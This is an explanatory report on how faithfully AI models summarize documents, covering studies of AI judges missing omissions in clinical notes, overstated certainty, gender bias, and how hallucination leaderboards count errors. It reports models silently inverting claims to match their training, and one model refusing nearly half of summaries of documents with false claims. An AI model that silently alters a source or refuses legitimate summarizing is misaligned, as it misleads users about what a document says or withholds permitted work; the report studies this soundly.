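In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues tested whether AI judges can find omissions in clinical notes. Published audits of AI scribes have found that omission is the most common error in these notes. The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and they designed one of the methods they recommend. They published their test notes, prompts and results on those notes, so others can check the work.

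The researchers first needed complete notes to test the judges against. Two public collections pair consultations with notes by clinicians, but all 98 notes the researchers examined had at least one material discrepancy with their transcripts. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies, material or not. Some notes also turned a doctor's tentative opinion into a definite diagnosis.

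The standard was strict, since a good short note can leave out some of what the doctor and patient said. But if clinicians' notes also have gaps and errors, an AI-written note that differs from a clinician's is not necessarily worse.

The researchers therefore built their own standard. For each consultation, a model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing any note, and other models checked the list. The researchers used the list to correct the clinician's note, then made a flawed copy by removing one fact. Removing a fact completely was difficult because 32% of the recorded facts appeared in more than one place. A panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts, and most of the others failed because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. In the finished set of 500 pairs, 298 had a fact removed and 202 had something added or altered.

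Two models that graded the importance of the facts without written criteria agreed barely more than they would by chance (0.177 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With written criteria, agreement reached 0.662, though this was between a different pair of models grading a different set of facts.

The researchers tried eight versions of a simple judge, which differed in three ways: whether the prompt covered only unsupported statements or also missing information, whether the judge answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether the researchers used one answer or combined eight. They measured how often each version rated the flawed note below the intact one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

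The eight AI judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed note contained something added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it had an omission. Even on omissions graded critical, the best judge scored only 0.68. Two of the judge designs showed the same gap when the researchers switched from a GPT model to a Gemini one. The gap may be specific to AI, since doctors in an earlier study missed omissions about as often as other errors.

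In practice a judge is given one note, with no complete version to compare it with. Of the eight judges, the one with the best paired score flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. A yes-or-no version flagged 42.3% of the notes with omissions, but also 32.1% of the complete ones. A company that relied on such judges could report few errors in notes with many omissions.

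### Listing the facts, then checking them

Rewording the judge's prompt did little to help. Composo's own judge had an instruction that omissions were not errors, and deleting it slightly lowered the paired score for omissions, from 0.518 to 0.505. Telling the judge to report omissions raised the score to only 0.556. The researchers also used a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the higher-scoring versions, but the gains disappeared on consultations the program had not used.

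Turning the search for gaps into specific questions did help. In Composo's multi-step method, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak entries and grades the rest, and the judge then looks for each fact in the note. The method flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

The prompt-rewriting program had produced a prompt based on the same idea. It told the judge to list the facts and check each one. The prompt performed poorly at first because the judge had no room to reason and so couldn't carry out the instruction. It worked much better once the judge was given room to reason.

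| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple judge, yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Simple judge, score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List, then check, in several steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List, then check, in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The list alone accounted for only about a third of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, a judge given the list but still giving one overall score improved from 0.570 to 0.634 on the paired test, while a judge that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786. An overall score can easily hide an omission, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average.

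The single prompt finds more omissions and costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the multi-step method. But it returns only a score, so someone still has to work out what is missing. The multi-step method identifies the missing fact, such as a drug allergy, which a person can check quickly.

Both methods still miss most notes with omissions, and they do worst when the omitted fact appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the multi-step method flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. Less information is lost here, but the fact was usually under a different heading, where a hurried reader might not look.

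The figures also come from notes with one planted error each, and no clinician outside the company has confirmed that the removed facts would matter to a doctor. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the multi-step method flagged 22.4% of those in which an earlier review had verified no error, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of these flags may have pointed to real omissions that the review missed. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold for these notes, the prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of the others.

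Checking a list of source facts cannot reveal what a note has added. The multi-step method scored 0.661 on the paired test for added or altered content, lower than all eight simple judges. Fox and colleagues therefore recommend also running a separate judge for unsupported statements.

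## What summaries change

Distortions can mislead a reader as badly as inventions or omissions. The table shows six kinds, using invented sentences from the housing file.

| Distortion | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Raised certainty | The damp may have made Ms Okafor's asthma worse. | The damp made Ms Okafor's asthma worse. |
| Widened scope | There was mould on one wall of the bedroom. | There was mould on the walls of the flat. |
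| Reversed negation | The surveyor could not rule out a second leak. | The surveyor ruled out a second leak. |
| Plan recorded as done | Mr Hale agreed to replace the pipe by 1 April. | Mr Hale replaced the pipe by 1 April. |
| Changed number | The repair would cost £480. | The repair would cost £840. |
| Wrong speaker | Mr Hale said that Ms Okafor kept the windows shut all winter. | Ms Okafor said that she kept the windows shut all winter. |

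A quick comparison with the source can miss any of these. A reader in a hurry may look for a passage on the same subject and stop once they find it. This catches an insertion, because a search of the file for Ms Okafor's email, which the summary invented, finds nothing. But a search for "windows" finds a sentence about her keeping them shut, and the summary is wrong only about who said so. In a long transcript, the speaker's name may be several lines above that sentence.

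The other five are also easy to miss. "May have" and "not" are short, and the words around them match the source. The source mentions mould on one wall of the flat, so it seems to support the wider claim. The date of the repair is correct, and the wrong price has the right digits. But a tribunal relying on this summary would believe the pipe was already fixed and Ms Okafor had admitted to keeping her windows shut.

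AI models used to check summaries can also miss such changes. *Sci2Pol* (2025), which tested how well models turn scientific papers into policy briefs, reports that leading models often marked overstated claims as fully supported, despite caveats in the source paper.

### Findings that grow

Scientific papers are useful for checking whether summaries widen the scope of a claim, because researchers usually state whom they studied, for how long and with what result. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading medical and science journals and 100 full medical articles. The summaries came from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek.

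The researchers called a conclusion generalized if it made a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective", reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Two people coded the texts, and a third, who did not know which ones came from a model, agreed closely with them on a sample of 100.

According to the conclusion of one abstract, two doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety, which the original conclusion did not mention.

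Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many summaries contained one, first after a plain request and then after a request that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

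Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, much as telling people not to think of something makes it harder to avoid, but they did not test this. Claude 2, one of the older models, produced 19 generalized conclusions after a plain request, about as many as the abstracts did.

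For the full articles, the researchers compared the AI summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts had summarized the same 100 papers for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times higher in the AI summaries than in the experts' summaries. Press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have done worse than the journal's experts.

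The coding is strict. Changing "coffee did not result in" extra heartbeats to "coffee does not increase" them counts as an overgeneralization, just as the dulaglutide summary does. The researchers did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader claim. They found that most of the models often widened conclusions, but did not measure how many of the changes could affect a prescription.

The models may also read some statements more broadly than their authors intended. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how scientists, laypeople and two leading models interpret generics, and suggests this is one reason for overly broad summaries.

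### Changes in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with certainty in newer models. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, they asked models to paraphrase single sentences or rewrite them for another audience. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared the two versions without being told which was the original. In one example, a radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray, but the paraphrase by Qwen3 8B, a small open model, gave it as the explanation.

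When asked to rewrite scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times*, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty expressed in 46.1% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 55.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 69.5%. Claude and Gemini mostly raised it, while GPT-5.4 lowered it about twice as often as it raised it. By the same measure, news versions written by people changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases, although those writers were not following the same instructions.

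These judgments are partly subjective. The people who rated a sample of the pairs agreed only weakly with one another (0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement), though GPT-5.4 mini's judgments matched their average opinion better than a typical rater's did.

News writing also tends to lead to stronger wording than summarizing does. In a further test, five other models were given whole abstracts and tasks that included summarizing. They changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and raised it three to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In whole radiology reports, the certainty of only 2% to 5% of the sentences changed. Belem and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because they have not fully validated the method for longer texts.

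Small changes can build up when a model works on text that a model has already rewritten. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% were more certain than the original after one round and 40% were after five. The same could happen when a model summarizes notes that are already AI summaries.

The evidence on remedies conflicts. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of zero, which cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of zero increased changes in certainty, and Roig found that it increased invented answers in most models. Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend Claude, but in the 2026 news task Claude Opus 4.7 raised certainty twice as often as GPT-5.4.

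Detailed instructions worked better than the general request for accuracy. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the source's meaning and level of certainty, and to add nothing unsupported. The share of news sentences that were more or less certain than the source fell from 64.3% to 41.9%, and increases in certainty no longer clearly outnumbered decreases.

In medicine, a change in certainty can turn a lack of evidence into a negative finding. "No evidence of benefit" may mean only that nobody has run a good trial, whereas "no benefit" means that the treatment does not work. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 sometimes confused the two and also overstated weak evidence. When asked whether surgery to fix the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy use their arms, it acknowledged that there were no randomized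 trials but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". The study tested answers to questions, but a summary of the same research would need to make the same distinction.

### When a model contradicts its source

Belem and colleagues found almost no link between a model's agreement with a scientific finding and how it changed the certainty with which the finding was stated. Agreement matters more when the model's training strongly contradicts a claim in the document.

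To measure this, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues built 940 pairs of short documents for *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026). The documents in each pair differed only in one claim, which each presented as the conclusion of a large study. In one pair, the first document said infants should sleep on their backs, as doctors advise, and the second said they sleep most safely on their stomachs. The researchers asked 22 model versions for a one-sentence summary of each document. A judge model sorted the summaries under eight labels, illustrated here with invented examples.

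| Label | Summary of the document that recommends stomach sleeping |
|---|---|
| Faithful | The study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. |
| Open disclaimer | The study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. [Note: this contradicts medical advice.] |
| Hedging | The study claims that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. |
| Editorial label | The study falsely concluded that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. |
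| Appended correction | The study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. However, they should sleep on their backs. |
| Reframing | This appears to be a fictional study about how infants sleep. |
| Refusal | The model declines to write a summary. |
| Silent inversion | The study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their backs. |

Only the first two labels count as faithful. For each model, the researchers calculated:

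faithfulness gap = % faithful when the claim agrees with the model's training − % faithful when it conflicts

Every model had a gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Larger models tended to have larger gaps. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points in its 8-billion-parameter version and 26.1 points in its 70-billion-parameter version. Telling the larger version to reason first widened its gap to 40.7 points. Nearly all the summaries were faithful when the documents took positions on contested political or moral questions.

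Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap after a plain request, but most of its failures were visible to the user. On documents with false or prejudiced claims about health, science or social groups, it refused to write 46.6% of the summaries and silently inverted 1.3%. One version of Tulu 3 70B, an open model, silently inverted 46.9%. A silent inversion is worse than a refusal because it leaves the user believing that the document said the opposite of what it did.

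Zahraei and colleagues could trace when the inversions appeared because intermediate versions of Tulu 3 are available. The model inverted 6.2% of these summaries after training on example answers. The rate rose to 46.9% after the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trained the model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. The researchers suspect that the marking penalized summaries that faithfully repeated harmful claims.

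The researchers tested part of this explanation by training a smaller model with and without safety examples. Leaving out the safety examples raised faithfulness on the harmful documents by 7.5 points, but narrowed the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2. Safety training explains some of the problem with harmful claims but little of the overall gap. Part of that gap comes from the model's stored knowledge, which competes with any document it summarizes. When the researchers instead changed the preference pairs to favor faithful summaries, the gap fell by half.

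Silent inversions may be much rarer outside such tests. When seven models summarized 328 real posts containing health misinformation, only two of the 4,592 responses were silent inversions. Depending on the model, 37.2% to 45.7% of responses to a plain request still counted as unfaithful, mostly because they hedged. But the definition of hedging includes phrases such as "according to the document", which are ordinary attribution in a legal or news summary, so many readers would consider some of these responses careful.

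### Flagging a claim or altering it

Readers may well want a summary to flag false claims. A parent who asks for a summary of an article that recommends stomach sleeping needs to know that the advice is dangerous. Zahraei and colleagues accept this, so they count an open disclaimer as faithful, but they object to changes the reader cannot see.

Sometimes the reader needs to know the false claim. A doctor has to know what a patient mistakenly believes, and the tribunal has to know that Ms Okafor wrongly said "Monday".

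An acceptable flag for a possible error lets the reader tell which words come from the document. A labelled note after the summary does this, but a sentence beginning "However" might make the reader think the correction is in the document itself. Replacing "confirmed" with "claims" is harder to classify, because it signals doubt without showing whether the doubt comes from the model or the document.

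An instruction to be faithful can unintentionally stop a model from openly flagging doubts about a claim. The researchers told models to report only what the document stated and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment. This helped most models but made five of 15 less faithful. One was Gemma 3 12B, which had often repeated a prejudiced claim and added a disclaimer. Under the instruction, which ruled out disclaimers, its faithfulness on such documents fell by 26.3 points. A request to report every claim as written and put any doubts in a separate note would at least let the model flag them.

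### The same record for a man and a woman

Some distortions show up only across many summaries. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people receiving care in London and made a male and a female version of each. The versions differed only in gendered words such as "Mr" and "she", so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model. Four models summarized every version at six lengths, giving 29,616 summaries.

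Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. Gemma, a Google model of similar size also released in 2024, showed the most. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times versus 276, and "complex" 167 times versus 105. Words for physical health were about 5% more common in the men's summaries.

In one pair of summaries, Gemma described an 84-year-old man with a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package, but described the female version of the patient as independent "despite her limitations". In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "health complications".

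The differences came mainly from what Gemma left out and how it worded the rest. Invented details explain very little of them. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had added one that wasn't in the record. A care manager who reads only the woman's summary has no reason to suspect a problem, and comparing it with her record might not reveal one, because the phrase "health complications" is accurate.

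A single pair of summaries can differ by chance, so the totals are better evidence than the examples. The models were small and are now old, and the study did not test whether the wording changed anyone's care. But councils allocate care by need, so a summary that plays down a woman's needs could delay or reduce her care.

### AI summaries and expert summaries

People distort their sources too. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a commentary that discusses the care-record study, describes Gemma as turning women's physical problems into emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Rickman found that Gemma used more mental-health terms for men, and that an older model, BART, not Gemma, used "emotional" more for women. The commentary's main point, that choosing a model is a clinical decision, does not depend on this detail. Earlier studies cited by Belem and colleagues suggest that about 30% of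 scientific findings are exaggerated as people pass them on through the media.

AI summaries therefore need to be compared with summaries written by people. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Ten specialists each wrote a summary of 200 to 300 words answering one clinical question. Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same questions in early 2025, using software that searched a medical database and gave them the abstracts it found. The specialists then scored summaries on questions other specialists had answered, out of 10, without knowing who or what had written them.

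| Average score | Specialists | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

None of the differences between Sonnet and the specialists was statistically significant, but with only ten questions the study could easily have missed a real difference. The reviewers preferred the specialist's summary in 26 of 50 comparisons, compared with about 12 if they had chosen at random among the four. They correctly identified the human author 32 times. They valued clinical judgment and good references, but one thought GPT-4o's answer might be more useful than the specialist's because it gave doses.

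The experts and Sonnet scored almost the same on correctness, but Sonnet lost the fewest points for fabricated content and the experts lost the fewest for misinterpreting the literature. Reviewers who checked only for fabrication would have ranked Sonnet first.

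## How error rates are counted

Published error rates for AI summaries range from below 1% to more than 60%, so whether the third premise is correct that they are low depends partly on which figure someone picks. Some models are better than others, but the rate for a single model can also vary several-fold depending on what is counted, what qualifies as an error, the reviewer and the documents.

### From sentences to summaries

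Reviewers of one large set of AI-written consultation notes found that 1.47% of the sentences were unsupported. A doctor signs whole notes, however, and needs to know how many of those contain an error. If every sentence has the same chance p of being unsupported, and one error makes another no more likely, the chance that a summary of n sentences contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a note of 25 sentences this is 1 − 0.9853^25, or 31%. The result depends heavily on length.

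| Sentences in the summary | Chance of at least one unsupported sentence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 14% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 50 | 52% |
| 100 | 77% |

Errors probably come in groups, though, because a muffled recording or an empty heading can cause several in the same note. In 100 notes of 25 sentences each, a rate of 1.47% means about 37 unsupported sentences. Independent errors would spread them over 31 notes. If the faulty notes had three each on average, only 12 notes would be faulty:

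share of summaries with an error = (n × p) ÷ average number of errors in a faulty summary

The share of notes with at least one unsupported sentence could be as high as 37%, if no note had more than one, or as low as 1.5%, if every sentence in the faulty notes was unsupported. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by reporting both the number of unsupported sentences and the number of notes that contain them, but many report only one.

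Neither count reflects how serious the errors are. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), an evaluation of AI-written clinical notes, compared an automated judge's findings with users' comments. The judge marked 4.5% of sentences as unsupported in the 23 notes that users had criticized for hallucination, and 8.5% in the other notes. This may be because one invented diagnosis bothers a doctor more than several harmless additions, or because the judge flags statements that doctors accept. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read Indian outpatient prescriptions, counts fabrications separately by severity, and classes an invented lab test as more serious than an invented detail about the prescriber.

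### Where inference ends and invention begins

A doctor who hears about burning stomach pain and months of daily ibuprofen may write "peptic ulcer disease" in the notes without saying it aloud. If an AI scribe does the same, whether that counts as an error depends on the review standard, which is the rule reviewers use to judge doubtful statements.

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, measured how much this rule matters. They had a model write notes from 100 consultations and an AI judge check every claim. Under the strict standard, the judge had to flag anything that nobody had explicitly said. Under the looser one, it could consult medical reference works and accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names, stock clinical phrases and reasonable medical inferences. The average share of claims flagged in the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. Human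 annotators flagged 10.4%.

Part of the fall comes from correcting the strict judge's mistakes. It had rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient's words were "No vomiting though", and the drug name lisinopril because the patient used the brand name, Zestril. But the looser judge also accepted "alert, in no acute distress", which nobody said, and a suggestion to consider referring the patient to a specialist, which the doctor never made. Both are insertions, even if they are sensible, and someone reading the note would take the first for the doctor's observation and the second for the doctor's plan.

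The sample note printed in the paper contains two inferences that go too far. It lists peptic ulcer disease as the diagnosis, without "likely", although the doctor was still ordering tests. It also gives the patient a "15 pack-year" smoking history. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, but the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. If he smoked half a pack a day, the note's figure is twice his actual exposure.

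The looser judge and the human annotators had similar averages, but they may not have flagged the same claims. The researchers also work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and benefits from a standard that gives low error rates. An error rate of 9.1% of claims isn't obviously low, since a note with 40 claims would have three or four unsupported ones. The right standard also depends on the reader. The doctor who saw the patient can quickly confirm an inference, but a colleague who reads the note a year later can't tell it from something the patient or doctor said.

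### Errors that human reviewers miss

Researchers usually treat human judgments as the correct answers when they test an automatic detector. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) give reasons to doubt those judgments. By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. If each faithful sentence scores 1 and each unfaithful one scores 0, the summary should get the lowest score among its sentences, so one with two faithful sentences and one unfaithful sentence should score 0. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people instead judge by overall impression, which is closer to the average (0.67 here), and pass the summary.

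Researchers had five open models judge every sentence in four collections of summaries, where people had given each summary a single label. In two of the collections, the human labels matched the average of a summary's sentence scores better than they matched its lowest sentence score, whichever model did the judging. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models. The differences were small, and the models disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 29% of sentences.

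The researchers' rereading of individual summaries is more convincing. They looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in one collection and 40% in another. An annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences against the source and found that 61 were unfaithful. Some of these contained only stray website text, but others overstated the source or attributed a statement to the wrong person.

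Error rates taken from such labels therefore tend to be too low. The labels can also mislead developers choosing a detector, because a lenient detector that misses the same errors as the reviewers will seem more accurate than a strict one.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, publishes a widely used ranking of models by how often they add unsupported content to summaries. It gives every model the same articles and asks for a summary of each, at most a fifth as long as the original. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not infer", so an inference that Vachhani and colleagues would accept violates it.

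The error rate covers only the articles a model summarized. If a model refuses the ten hardest of 100 articles and makes errors in nine of the rest, its rate is nine out of 90, or 10%, regardless of how it would have done on the ten it refused. Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarized, and its chart of the 25 best models included only those that summarized at least 95%.

In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* showed hallucination rates of 0.6% for a model called Finix and 0.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Those rates came from summaries of about 1,000 articles with a median length of 217 words. Later that year, Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones, including legal, medical and technical texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The lowest rate on the new set was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%, and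 the newly released Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%.

Vectara found higher error rates with longer and more complex articles, but the models had not become worse. Vectara had also revised the prompt, so the articles may not explain the whole increase. By May 2026, it was also using a newer version of its detector, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*. In mid-2026, the website CodingFleet reported error rates on the harder test of 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

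An automatic detector also makes mistakes of its own, and they affect the rate in a predictable way:

measured rate = true rate × share of faulty summaries flagged + (1 − true rate) × share of sound summaries flagged

Suppose a detector flags 80% of faulty summaries and 5% of sound ones. If 20% of a model's summaries are faulty, the measured rate is also 20%, because the misses and false alarms cancel out. If only 2% are faulty, the measured rate is 6.5%, and three quarters of the flagged summaries are sound. Measured differences between good models can therefore come largely from false alarms. When the measured rate is only 0.7%, there can be few false alarms, but the detector may have missed errors. If it caught only half of the faulty summaries, the true rate could be as high as 1.4%.

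In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested the free version of HHEM, Vectara's hallucination detector, on four collections of summaries that people had labelled. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries a detector flags and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%. HHEM averaged 65.8%, and the best general-purpose model, GPT-4o, averaged 77.4%. Most of the researchers worked at Vectara, which makes the modest result for the company's detector more credible. They also point out that a model could avoid hallucinations by copying parts of the article. The leaderboard does not penalize omissions, which AI judges are poor at finding.

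### Disputed summaries

Detectors do worst on the summaries where a second opinion would be most useful. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses passages from Vectara's first leaderboard on which popular detectors often disagreed. Eleven annotators, mostly specialists in hallucination detection, marked the errors in 660 summaries by ten models. The best detector reached a balanced accuracy of 58%, and several were within a few points of guessing. Even the annotators' first independent judgments agreed no better than chance in some batches, and agreement improved only after they discussed the cases.

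The annotators sorted the errors into three groups. "Unwanted" errors were clearly wrong, "benign" ones added something true or reasonable that the passage lacked, and "questionable" ones could be classed as either. Each model's error rate depends on which groups are counted as errors.

| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |
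| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 56% | 67% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from fourth place among the ten models to joint seventh when benign additions count as errors. A hospital that wants background explained and a court that wants nothing added could reasonably choose different models from the same results. These rates don't apply to ordinary summaries because Bao and colleagues deliberately picked difficult cases.

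Tamber and colleagues used the annotations to build a better detector, FaithJudge. They give an AI judge other models' summaries of the same article, with the human annotators' marks and comments, which show the mistakes that models tend to make on that article. FaithJudge's balanced accuracy on the disputed summaries was 84%, compared with 68.8% for the best earlier method they tried. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 sound ones. It needs human annotations for every article, so it can't check a document that a user has just supplied.

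The FaithJudge leaderboard combines the disputed articles with a second set of news articles and two other tasks, answering questions from supplied passages and describing businesses from structured data. GPT-4o's overall error rate was 15.9%. It failed on 40% of the disputed articles, 10% of the other news articles and 5% of the questions, so the rate depends heavily on the material, even with the same model and judge. Even the easier sets lean towards difficult material, because the researchers removed sources on which no earlier model had made an error. In the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), overall rates ranged from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, both of which are now old.

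### FACTS Grounding

Google's researchers test longer and more varied responses. In FACTS Grounding, a model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request to summarize it, rewrite it or answer a question about it, using only that document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a response fails if even one of its claims lacks support. It also fails if it doesn't properly address the request, so a model can't score well by writing "The company faced challenges in Q3" when the user asked why revenue fell. Two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, assess every response, and the researchers average their results.

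Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in December 2025, at 74.2%, so about a quarter of its responses failed. GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

These failure rates are much higher than those for the first version of the test, although the prompts are the same. The researchers had replaced the judges and slightly reworded the judges' instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.3% on the old version, according to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, and 69.9% on the new one, according to Cheng and colleagues. Its failure rate therefore doubled, from 14.7% to 30.1%, with little change except in the judging. With the FaithJudge figure, the same model has three quite different failure rates.

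| Test | Responses by Gemini 2.5 Flash that failed |
|---|---|
| FaithJudge | 6.3% |
| FACTS Grounding, old judges | 14.7% |
| FACTS Grounding, new judges | 30.1% |

Cheng and colleagues compared the new judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Their percentages imply that people failed 68 responses and passed 252. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed a similar number, 75, but was unreliable on individual responses, missing 35 of the 68 that people had failed and failing 42 that they had passed. GPT-5 missed only 22 but failed 69 that people had passed, so its overall failure rate was 36%, compared with 21% for people.

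### With a document and from memory

FACTS seems to offer a simple test of whether working from a supplied document is safer than answering from memory. The same 15 models were also tested on FACTS Parametric, where they answered factual questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, without a document or a search engine. Eleven models scored higher with a document, and four scored higher from memory.

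| Model | Passed with a document | Correct from memory | Declined to answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 14.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% | 67.6% |

The columns aren't directly comparable because a question from memory calls for one short fact, while a response about a document may make dozens of claims and fails if any one of them is wrong. If Gemini 3 Pro's responses each contained 20 claims and errors were independent, its 69% pass rate would mean that only about 1.8% of claims were wrong. The model answered roughly 22% of the questions from memory wrongly, so per claim it looks far more reliable when working from a document.

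That comparison is unfair in the other direction, because the memory questions were unusually hard. Cheng and colleagues kept only those that five capable open models had all failed to answer from memory, but for the document test they avoided prompts that needed expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning. Some failures are also refusals to answer rather than inventions. GPT-5 mini gave wrong answers to only about 16% of the memory questions because it declined to answer two thirds of them.

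Declining to answer matters even more in the best-known recent figures for answers from memory, which come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of knowledge on more than 40 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October figures, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

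It would be easy to set the 59% beside the 9.3% that GPT-5.5 scored on Vectara's leaderboard and conclude that a document makes a model six times safer. But the 59% leaves out all the questions the model got right. To find how often a model gives a wrong answer, one also needs its accuracy:

wrong answers as a share of all questions = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50% gives wrong answers to 20% of all questions. So does a model with an accuracy of 20% and a hallucination rate of 25%. In an earlier set of results on the Artificial Analysis site, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with little knowledge, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, because it declined nearly every question it could not answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%.

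The difficulty of the questions can also change. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' overall scores fell. Similarly, measured hallucination rates rose when Vectara changed its articles.

A fair test would ask the same model the same questions with and without the document and count the errors the same way. Cheng and colleagues report something close to this for two-step questions built from Wikipedia. The Gemini models available at the time answered 30% of the questions correctly without a search engine and 38% with one. The gain is small, but the models had to find the right pages themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how much a document supplied by the user would help.

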